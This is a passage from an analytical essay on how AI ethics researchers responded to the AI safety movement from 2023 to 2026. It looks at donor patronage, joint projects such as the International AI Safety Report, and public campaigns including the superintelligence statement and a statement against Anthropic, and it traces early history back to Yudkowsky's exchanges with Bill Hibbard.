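Gebru objected to Bostrom because of his racism, and she would have had the same reason to object if no billionaire had read him. Someone who blames patronage could reply that donors made Bostrom famous enough for Bengio to cite, and they probably did help.

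Critics treated MIRI and the Center for AI Safety no better than the Future of Life Institute. Again, they objected less to donations than to other ties, namely the Extropian past of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the AI executives' signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement.

Critics didn't treat researchers more gently for giving up industry money either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise the company, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives by that year. In *AGI*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) introduced the scenario as science fiction based on "TESCREAL nonsense", with hostility to China added.

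Money may matter more in how critics describe the groups' motives. In November 2026, Bender and Hanna introduced another episode by complaining that leading Democrats were getting closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". Accusing people of being motivated by money is easier when their organisation is funded by donations than when they are professors with salaries. Donor funding may therefore explain some of the contempt, even where it doesn't explain the disagreement.

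### Russell's friendlier reception

Russell seems to have avoided the harshest criticism, although he had been warning about superintelligence for longer than Hinton or Bengio. In February 2025 the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI invited him to speak. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes Russell's subject as "provably beneficial" AI, meaning systems whose actions people can limit with mathematical guarantees.

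Russell also helped create an organisation for both fields. According to the humanitarian group CDAC Network, he chaired a steering committee that met from May 2024 to give civil society a voice on safe and ethical AI. Its work led to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which became a legal nonprofit that November. Russell is its president.

The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Russell opened it by saying that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but was pursuing a third option. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* reports that Hinton and Mitchell both shared this urgency. Less than two years earlier, Mitchell had criticised Hinton for ignoring present harms. Crawford, whose 2016 essay was among the earliest attacks on AI safety, also took part, as did Tegmark. Mitchell's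 urgency may not have been about superintelligence, but none of them stayed away because of the others.

The association's second conference, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The programme covered more than controlling superintelligence. AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on human values and social norms, with talks on an index of AI and human rights and on how countries' AI policies match democratic values. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has since joined the association as an affiliate.

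Russell had closer ties to AI safety's donors than Hinton or Bengio had in 2023. Open Philanthropy helped fund the research centre he founded at Berkeley in 2016. The association has also received donor money. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a grant of $1.95 million in July 2026, after both conferences. Critics were therefore friendlier to a professor with donor money than to two with little or none, which is the reverse of what the patronage explanation predicts.

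This comparison is less decisive than it seems, because philosophers welcomed Russell at Oxford while former Google employees criticised Hinton. Russell also offered AI ethics researchers a share in a joint organisation, whereas Hinton said on television that their concerns were less serious than his. If many of these researchers stop attending now that the Future of Life Institute is paying, that will be better evidence that patronage affects their response than anything in Russell's history.

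### The International AI Safety Report

The largest joint project is a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks, which governments agreed to support at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Bengio chairs it, and the British government helps run it. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024) lists Deborah Raji among the writers and Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson among the senior advisers. Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist, and Nelson had led the White House's science office. Paul Christiano, another senior adviser, had close ties to AI safety's largest funder.

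In 2023, Raji complained that effective altruists were too well organised for civil rights groups to match. The next year she was writing a report on AI safety with people from the field's own network. Her objection to the network's power in Washington evidently did not stop her from working with its members. The British government's role may have made that easier, since she was not joining a donor's project.

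The subject matter may also have helped. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, by 96 experts, covers bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage and the concentration of the AI market, as well as biological weapons and loss of control. Raji was again one of the writers, and Hinton and Russell were senior advisers along with Narayanan and Nelson. The contributors said they still disagreed on major questions, but they could work together because the report summarised evidence without recommending policies, so they did not have to agree on what governments should do first.

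Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They say the narrower scope will complement other assessments, such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel. Narayanan and Nelson stayed on as senior advisers, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who studies the divide between the two fields, joined the writing group. Raji is no longer listed, though she may have left for unrelated reasons.

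Dropping bias and privacy was a reasonable way to avoid duplicating the United Nations' work, but it also gives critics a new example of future harms taking priority over present ones. Even without pressure from a billionaire, a government-backed project led by a university professor could provoke the oldest complaint about AI safety by leaving these topics out.

### Safety researchers who signed the ethics community's statement

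In June 2023, a few weeks after the statement on extinction, the FAccT conference's executive committee published its own statement. The committee urged policymakers to use tools researchers had already developed to design, audit and resist AI systems, and did not mention extinction. VentureBeat counted more than 150 signatories at first, including Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and the number later passed 250.

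FAccT's published list of signatories includes Gebru, Raji and Narayanan. It also includes Krueger, Roman Yampolskiy, Andrew Critch, and Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who all work on dangers from advanced AI. Anyone could ask to sign, so the list shows that some safety researchers were willing to support the ethics community's priorities, but not that the ethics community had accepted those researchers. Three years later, on their podcast, Bender and Hanna dismissed Krueger's evidence.

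Krueger joked about this imbalance in a blog post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He imagines future historians puzzling over ethics people who hate safety people because they mistake them for accelerationists, accelerationists who hate safety people because they mistake them for ethicists, and safety people who want to be friends with both. The joke flatters his own side, since Hinton's remarks on CNN were not especially friendly, but the signatures give it some support.

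### Other reasons for the difference in treatment

Most of the critics who cooperated with AI safety researchers were not the ones who had attacked the field. Narayanan and Nelson had written none of the best-known attacks on AI safety, while Gebru, Bender, Hanna and Mitchell are not listed as contributors to any of the three international reports. Narayanan and Nelson may always have been milder, in which case working with Bengio did not soften them. Raji and Mitchell are more interesting cases because both had publicly criticised AI safety before they worked or appeared with people from the field, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

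Fame also affects the comparison. Critics attacked Hinton when he was on the front page of the New York Times, and Bender and Hanna devoted an episode to Krueger's panel because Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted it. A little-known professor with the same opinions might escape criticism by going unnoticed. Hinton and Bengio are therefore a fairer comparison for the Future of Life Institute than an obscure academic, since all three had press attention in the same few months.

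Politics had also changed by 2025. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs notes that a few weeks after the first full international report, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the American government was interested in AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Krueger complains in the post that the Trump administration and technology interests dismiss AI safety by confusing it with "wokeness". When the same officials dismiss both fields, researchers have a reason to cooperate regardless of who funds them, so some of the goodwill in Paris may have come from having a shared opponent.

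None of these differences explains why Bengio, who had a university salary and a long record of concern about bias, got such a hostile reply from Gebru in 2023. It was enough for the harshest critics that he shared a belief about AI with the donor-funded groups and, like them, was willing to cite Bostrom.

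## What happened when AI safety groups turned to the public and against the companies

Between 2023 and 2026, many AI safety advocates stopped relying on private persuasion and began campaigning publicly, often against the AI companies. Technology donors still paid for much of the work, so the change is a rough natural experiment. Critics who mainly disliked AI safety's closeness to the industry should have softened, while those who thought the danger imaginary should have stayed as hostile as before. A few well-known critics did put their names beside those of AI safety advocates. The circle around Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender apparently did not, and most of the cooperation was on demands that did not require believing in superintelligence.

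### From private meetings to YouTube

For about a decade, AI safety's donors mostly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Advocates were wary of publicity because it might start a race to build superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* acknowledges that this fear was sensible, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

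The open letters of 2023 were public, but they did not mark a break with the companies. That May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all endorsed it.

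New groups were more confrontational. A Dutch entrepreneur founded PauseAI in 2023, and it holds small protests outside AI companies' offices. Stop AI's founders started their own group in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law. Three Stop AI protesters were later arrested for blocking OpenAI's doors. ControlAI lobbies politicians instead, but it is just as critical of the older AI safety organisations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that ControlAI used more than 500 words of its published plan to criticise Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

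By 2026 the campaigners were paying to reach large audiences. One YouTube video ControlAI paid for had 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000. In February the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. That month Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a protest that began outside Anthropic.

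The protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, so going public had not yet changed the membership that critics complained about. But seven of the dozen or so fellows in a program that trained online creators to talk about AI were women. One fellow, Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and whose audience is about 70% women, told the Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room".

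Some people in AI safety opposed the turn to the public. Anton Leicht, a prominent commentator, worries that a movement which takes up everyone's complaints about AI, including those about data centres and child safety, will end up dropping existential risk. His worry is the reverse of the distraction argument, in which AI ethics researchers fear that talk of extinction will draw attention away from present harms.

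### The ban on state AI laws, 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress slipped a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into the federal budget bill. Opposition grew only after the House had passed it. The opponents included left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the ban with a deal to cut it to five years and add exemptions, but the deal collapsed and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

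AI ethics and AI safety groups both opposed the ban on state AI laws. According to the AI Now Institute, Amba Kak, who helps to run it, testified against the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, which worries about both existing harms and existential threats, welcomed the resistance. Woolf describes no coordination between the two organisations, and they didn't need any, because state laws can deal with many kinds of harm and each group could defend them for its own reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the ban because it would have undone a child-protection law Texas had just passed.

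Fighting the same bill did not change what people believed about AI. Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist and critic of the technology industry, told Woolf that companies started talking about the probability of doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars. He thought a system that applies statistics to stored data could not threaten humanity's existence, except by putting everyone out of work and causing a revolution. Bender and Hanna had made much the same argument in *The AI Con*.

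The ban's supporters tried again in November 2025 through a defence bill, and more than 290 state legislators signed letters against the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The continuing threat to state laws gave both fields a lasting reason to work together.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, described the signatories as a mix of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. More than 71,000 people eventually signed, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō, according to the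 Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Altman, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one.

The demand was close to Gebru's longstanding recommendation to give up on AGI and build tools for particular purposes. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the institute's Anthony Aguirre as saying that people wanted AI tools for science and medicine, not AI designed to replace them. The institute also warned about lost jobs and civil liberties.

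Even so, the announcement names none of AI safety's best-known critics among the signatories. Four weeks later, Gebru wrote on social media that utopian and dystopian stories about a nonexistent superintelligence were marketing that companies like to push (Blockchain.News, *Timnit Gebru Slams AI 'Superintelligence' Marketing*, 2025). Her explanation doesn't fit the statement well, since the companies were trying to build what its signatories wanted to ban. But anyone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would find it odd to sign a petition against it.

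Journalists repeated the older complaint that AI safety neglects present harms. Futurism's *Steves Unite* pointed out that AI does not have to reach superintelligence to cause chaos, and listed misinformation, nonconsensual pornography and chatbot users' mental health crises.

A month earlier, AlgorithmWatch, the European group that had rejected the focus on AGI without insulting anyone, had explained why it kept its distance. Loi and colleagues wrote that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermist calculations rank extinction above every present harm. They also objected to the "outsized resources" behind longtermism and effective altruism, and thought both received them because they suited Silicon Valley. Money was therefore part of the objection even for polite critics, though Loi and colleagues devoted far more of the paper to the calculations. They also argued that longtermists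 choose to focus on risks that don't threaten the companies' business. That criticism is hard to apply to the Future of Life Institute, which the following month asked governments to outlaw the companies' main goal.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026

The Future of Life Institute found more partners when it made superintelligence one subject among several. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists more than 40 organisations as supporters, including ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen. Its principles include keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and social inclusion in AI, also joined. The declaration's website does not show the logos of AI Now or Gebru's institute, DAIR.

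Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the flood of funding for the opposing camps in AI had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embraced AI safety or, like the Trump administration, pushed back against it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Her organisation had nonetheless endorsed a declaration alongside some groups that receive this money.

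### "Not a safe AI company", November 2026

The Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They say the company is racing to be the first to build AI systems that build better AI systems, even though it warns that such systems could escape human control. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

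This was a reversal for the Center for AI Safety. Amodei was among the most famous signatories of its 2023 statement, and now it was campaigning against Anthropic, the company he runs. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the campaign had gathered more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering on record.

Two prominent critics of AI safety signed: Rumman Chowdhury, who had attributed the fear of AI to privilege in 2023, and Émile Torres, who had helped coin the acronym TESCREAL. They joined Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Simone Browne, a scholar of race and surveillance, also signed. An early version of the list, with roughly 90 names, does not include Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell or Kate Crawford, though any of them could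 have signed later.

Torres was still hostile to AI safety, having attacked effective altruism and Anthropic together two months earlier, and signing a statement against Anthropic continued that attack. Chowdhury's signature is better evidence that hostility had eased, but she did not have to say that AI might escape control, only that Anthropic says so and behaves inconsistently. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. If he could sign without reconciling with AI safety, so could the others. Hendrycks himself said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

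One of the signatories, Geoffrey Irving, is chief scientist of Resolution, which had received the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Irving publicly called Anthropic unsafe on the eve of its share sale, though a critic might have expected him to keep quiet. This is some evidence that the donors don't silence the researchers they fund, but Irving is only one person, and a researcher who already has a grant is freer to speak than one who is still applying.

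### Attacks from the Trump administration and the industry

AI safety's donors also came under attack from people with no interest in AI ethics. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread that received more than 173 million views, and concern about AI rose sharply. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit fears about AI before those fears led to legislation.

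Shyam Sankar, a longtime executive at the defence software company Palantir, published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) in the Free Press. The article describes effective altruism as a set of "overlapping institutions and fortunes" and compares the people who warn of doom to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Gebru had also written of a small, wealthy movement that wanted to decide everyone's future. But she wanted AI companies held responsible for the harm they do, while Sankar complained that effective altruists were trying to restrict people's access to AI.

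Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was spreading such attacks. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that the industry supports. Other frequent posters had no known connection to the industry, and a few were left-wing writers who dismiss fears about AI as hype.

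Johnston was not neutral. He published the analysis in Model Republic, which is linked to The Midas Project, an AI watchdog he founded and runs, and he later signed the statement against Anthropic. Because he looked for accounts that were already promoting the attacks, his data can show who promoted them most, but not what share of all criticism of AI safety comes from the industry.

### Did a common opponent bring the two sides closer?

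The Trump administration was hostile to both AI ethics and AI safety, which might have led AI ethics researchers to defend AI safety, or at least to pause their attacks on it. Forlini reports a worry that the attacks on effective altruism would instead destroy the common ground forming on AI rules.

The hostility showed little sign of easing. On 25 September, Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, published *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026), a parody of AI safety's money, members and predictions. In it, governments ignore ordinary drone accidents and spend almost all their money on young graduates and bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Gebru went on dismissing superintelligence as marketing, and Bender and Hanna were still calling AI safety people grifters in November.

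Left-wing criticism of the donors also continued. Five days after the statement against Anthropic, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists, not to distant strangers. The magazine noted that Manifund, which funds AI safety projects, had just hired Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud.

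Some milder critics moved closer to AI safety groups, though they had begun before the attacks of September 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, wrote an article with the *AI 2027* team about where the two groups agree. Narayanan had also advised Yoshua Bengio's international safety report, so he was already willing to work with people who feared superintelligence.

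### The complaint from inside AI safety

People who take the danger seriously have also objected to AI safety's ties with the companies. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published online in AI Frontiers, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. On the same site, Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies dream of a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. His warning is very close to Gebru and Torres's claim that the people building AGI want a posthuman future, but he heads an AI safety organisation.

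Other insiders have raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over its approach to safety, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts around 2024, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

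These complaints are good evidence that closeness to the industry causes resentment by itself. Kokotajlo has spent years warning about the risk, so he can't be objecting because he thinks it is a fantasy. He and Filan don't regard the whole field as a con, but they want the AI safety movement to be more independent. Patronage seems able to cause distrust even among people who agree about the danger, but it seems to cause contempt mostly among critics who also think the danger is made up.

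### Which campaigns AI ethics researchers joined

The table compares how AI ethics people and groups responded to each campaign.

| Campaign | Did supporters have to take superintelligence seriously? | Response from AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Mostly | Gebru, Bender and Mitchell objected |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Yes | DAIR's Dylan Baker objected; FAccT's leaders issued their own priorities |
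| Against the ban on state laws, 2025 | No | AI Now also opposed the ban |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yes | No leading critic among the signatories named at the launch |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Not necessarily | The Center for AI and Digital Policy joined; AI Now and DAIR are not listed |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Chowdhury and Torres signed; Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Crawford are not on the early list |

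AI ethics researchers were more willing to join campaigns that did not require them to endorse a belief they rejected. Who organised the campaign seems to have mattered less. The Center for AI Safety ran both the extinction statement, which AI ethics researchers criticised, and the statement on Anthropic, which two of them signed. But the Center had also turned against a leading company between the two statements, which could explain the difference equally well. The superintelligence statement helps to separate these explanations. It was hostile to the companies, but signing it still meant taking superintelligence seriously, and the best-known critics apparently stayed away. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only six campaigns and incomplete lists of signatories.

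Torres is an exception, because they supported Stop AI, a group that wants to stop AGI, while attacking the rest of AI safety. They appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast and posted a photograph of themselves in its T-shirt. Stop AI is openly hostile to effective altruism, and one of its protesters interrupted the movement's main conference to insult the audience. Its break with effective altruism may have made it acceptable to Torres. Yudkowsky also campaigns to stop AGI, but Torres still attacks him, partly over his writing about military force. Torres cares about who the campaigners are and what future they want, as well as whether they oppose the companies.

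### Why this says little about 2005 or 2015

By the time AI safety groups began to campaign against the companies, most people in AI ethics had already formed an opinion of the groups. Chowdhury and Gebru had been criticising AI safety for years. Transformer reports that the public now finds it very hard to separate AI safety from effective altruism (EA), and quotes a former Biden official who said that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil". A critic who had never heard of Bankman-Fried or the pause letter might have responded quite differently to the groups' demands.

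The technology had also changed. In 2025 campaigners could talk to parents about chatbots and to workers about their jobs, and then bring up the risk of losing control of AI. In 2015 few people used anything they would have called AI, so a mass campaign would have had little everyday experience to draw on. There were also fewer AI companies to campaign against, since OpenAI was only founded that December and Anthropic did not exist.

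AI safety also kept its donors. Vitalik Buterin's gift had made the Future of Life Institute rich, and Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety. Even Transformer, which urged the field to find ordinary supporters, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Because the groups that turned against technology companies after 2023 had technology donors, we can't infer from critics' reactions to them how critics would have responded to a movement that had never taken the money.

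## Whether the early advocates could have found other backers and allies

Between 2000 and 2016, AI safety's founders could have sought support from universities, the general public, governments and older foundations, or people worried about AI's present harms. They built a base at Oxford, decided against campaigning in public, and won a few grants from governments and foundations. An alliance with AI ethics researchers became possible only around 2014, because AI ethics barely existed as a field before then. Plans and emails from the time show that some of what critics later disliked, including a contempt for politics, predated the large donors.

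### The plan to court Silicon Valley

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted rich technologists as backers before he had an institute or any money. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he hoped to build smarter-than-human AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before nanotechnology could destroy the world. The plan was to speed AI up, not to make it safe, and he marked much of it obsolete after the Singularity Institute opened in 2000. But the institute later acted on similar ideas about money.

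Yudkowsky thought foundations might be the best source of money at first, but they pay for particular projects, whereas a rich individual can pay for whatever the institute considers most urgent. He considered offering foundations an AI that taught children mathematics, but only as a last resort, because it would divert scarce talent. He didn't count on ordinary donors either, since charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large ones. Ideally, the institute would lead a "Silicon Crusade" and become the favourite charity of every technology millionaire.

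He also wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI, and evade the rules if those attempts succeeded. In his view, engineers should make the final decisions about the AI's design, not a government, a vote or even the institute's own board.

Yet Yudkowsky also worried about donors. He dreaded a board of funders who had thought the project sounded cool, then lost their nerve when the AI was ready and began to meddle with its design. To guard against this, he proposed letting staff leave with the code and publishing the institute's accounts, including everyone's salary. Peter Thiel's large donations came about seven years later, so he can't have caused the preference for technology money or the distrust of politics, though he may have rewarded both.

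### Building inside universities

Being at Oxford helped Nick Bostrom find a donor for the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune writing and consulting about computing, gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the institute. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from another philosopher and made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to the institute's folklore, he then sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner.

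The table shows the main funding sources listed in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute by Anders Sandberg (2024), who worked there.

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
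| Private donors | before 2016 | about £1 million |
| Elon Musk's grant programme at the Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017–2018 | £14.9 million |

For its first ten years, the institute's money came mainly from Martin and an insurer. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres still put Bostrom at the centre of their theory, because of his ideas, his racist email and his place in the transhumanist movement. If critics had objected mostly to Silicon Valley's money, they should have found him one of the least objectionable people in AI safety.

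The institute also belonged to the same social world as Yudkowsky's. It started the blog Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong grew. Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind presented at its 2011 conference on AI. Its Oxford affiliation could even add to AI ethics researchers' grievance. *Cosmos-politanism*, a study of transhumanist politics, observes that philosophers at leading universities gave transhumanism scholarly credibility while billionaires backed its most ambitious projects.

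Advocates who wanted to grow quickly had good reasons not to rely on universities. In its early years the Oxford institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they had to write papers that the rest of the university would recognise as philosophy. From 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, and as a result much of Open Philanthropy's largest grant went unspent. Sandberg recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The team working on AI governance left Oxford in 2021 to escape such rules, and the faculty closed the rest of the institute in April 2024. Sandberg is not neutral about the faculty, but the closure strongly supports his side.

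Universities and technology donors were not really alternatives. Jaan Tallinn, a technology donor, was one of the three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012. More university posts would still have given AI safety researchers colleagues who disagreed with them and students who hadn't come through LessWrong, which might have reduced the rift with AI ethics researchers a little over time. But they would still have been attacked, as Yoshua Bengio was while on a professor's salary.

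### AI researchers' doubts, 2009 to 2016

To build a larger base in universities, the early advocates would have needed computer scientists who took the danger seriously, and for years there were very few. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. One group discussed the pace of progress and loss of control, another discussed shorter-term problems such as privacy and the criminal use of AI, and a third discussed ethical and legal questions such as who is liable when an autonomous system does damage. None of the 25 participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

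The AAAI panel doubted that AI would improve itself explosively or that people would lose control of it on a large scale. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), its interim report, recorded a suggestion that researchers tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". This is close to the distraction argument that Kate Crawford made in the New York Times seven years later. The suggestion came from people who built AI, and they didn't mention anyone's donors.

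The panel did want more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, which later became one of the main subjects of AI safety research. A visitor from the Singularity Institute might have found common ground with the panel on this. But at least some rationalists missed the report when it came out, which suggests the two groups had little contact.

Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later described its reaction in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Future of Life Institute. He recalled that the panel had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computer vision was finally starting to work. On this account, researchers became more receptive because AI improved, and different donors could not have made that happen much sooner.

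Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did not persuade everyone. Andrew Ng, who had been on the panel, compared the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another panellist, polled AAAI fellows in 2016 to show that experts disagreed with Bostrom, and 92.5% of the 80 who answered thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in their essay on existential risk that a danger can be worth preparing for even if it is decades off. But many of the scientists who would have reviewed grant proposals and appointed professors did not yet see a problem to solve.

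### Campaigning in public

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed almost exactly what Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. He believed in superintelligence and feared what the rich would do with it. Hibbard (2002) argued in *Public Education and Control*, a chapter of his book on intelligent machines, that such machines would serve everyone only if the public understood the issues and took control of their design.

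In May 2003, Hibbard told the Singularity Institute that only a strong public movement pressing for regulation could force wealthy organisations to design AI in everyone's interest (*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, 2003). He also gave a fair description of the data centres and chatbots of 2026, expecting the most powerful systems to run on $5 billion computers rather than researchers' desktops, and the dangerous ones to form close relationships with huge numbers of people.

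Yudkowsky replied within a day in an email, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003), arguing that Hibbard had the wrong model of AI. Hibbard imagined AI systems as powerful tools that would arrive gradually, with officials able to inspect them and tell whether they were safe. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself very rapidly, and he thought nobody yet knew how to give it any values reliably. He therefore worried that its builders would make a mistake, rather than that the wrong people would take control of it. In his view, people who argued about whose values the AI should have were arguing about "who gets to commit suicide". If he was right about the technology, a public campaign would have achieved nothing useful, because no regulator could have recognised a safe design.

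The argument continued for weeks. Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard (2003) replied that he wanted regulation because AI would probably be unsafe without it, not because he had all the answers about how to regulate, and he later supplied a draft. In another message, which survives on Hibbard's website as an extract he chose, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard concluded that the institute had contempt for the democratic process because it had contempt for the general public.

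Hibbard's sentence could have come from Gebru in 2022, but he wrote it when the institute was tiny and before Thiel became a major donor. It shows that AI safety's tone could offend even someone who shared its main fear, without a billionaire's involvement.

Hibbard developed the alternative in his 2005 essay *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*. He argued that people's roughly equal intelligence has helped societies become more equal, but that machines could end that equality and leave a small elite in charge. He wanted a movement like those for the environment, consumer safety and arms control, along with treaties and public money for regulated research. He admitted that this would fail if AI took off too fast for the public to respond, but he expected that even a superintelligence would need time to learn about the world.

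The Singularity Institute continued to recruit talented people rather than seek support from voters. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) proposed recruiting at mathematics olympiads, befriending professors, and expanding the Singularity Summit, which drew about 1,000 people. The institute's public outreach consisted mainly of books, videos and selected press interviews. MIRI (2013) later announced that it had narrowed its work to research alone.

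A campaign in 2005 would probably have stayed small, since AI was even further from everyday life than in 2015, and researchers already resented alarm from outsiders. It also wouldn't have satisfied critics who think superintelligence is a fantasy. Hibbard's essay discusses letting people move their minds into machines if they accept altered values, which would have done little to reassure Gebru and Torres. But the campaign would have given AI safety a record of siding with the public against rich companies long before it needed one. When Yudkowsky turned to public campaigning two decades later, critics had many years of evidence that he had not wanted their help.

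### Government and foundation money

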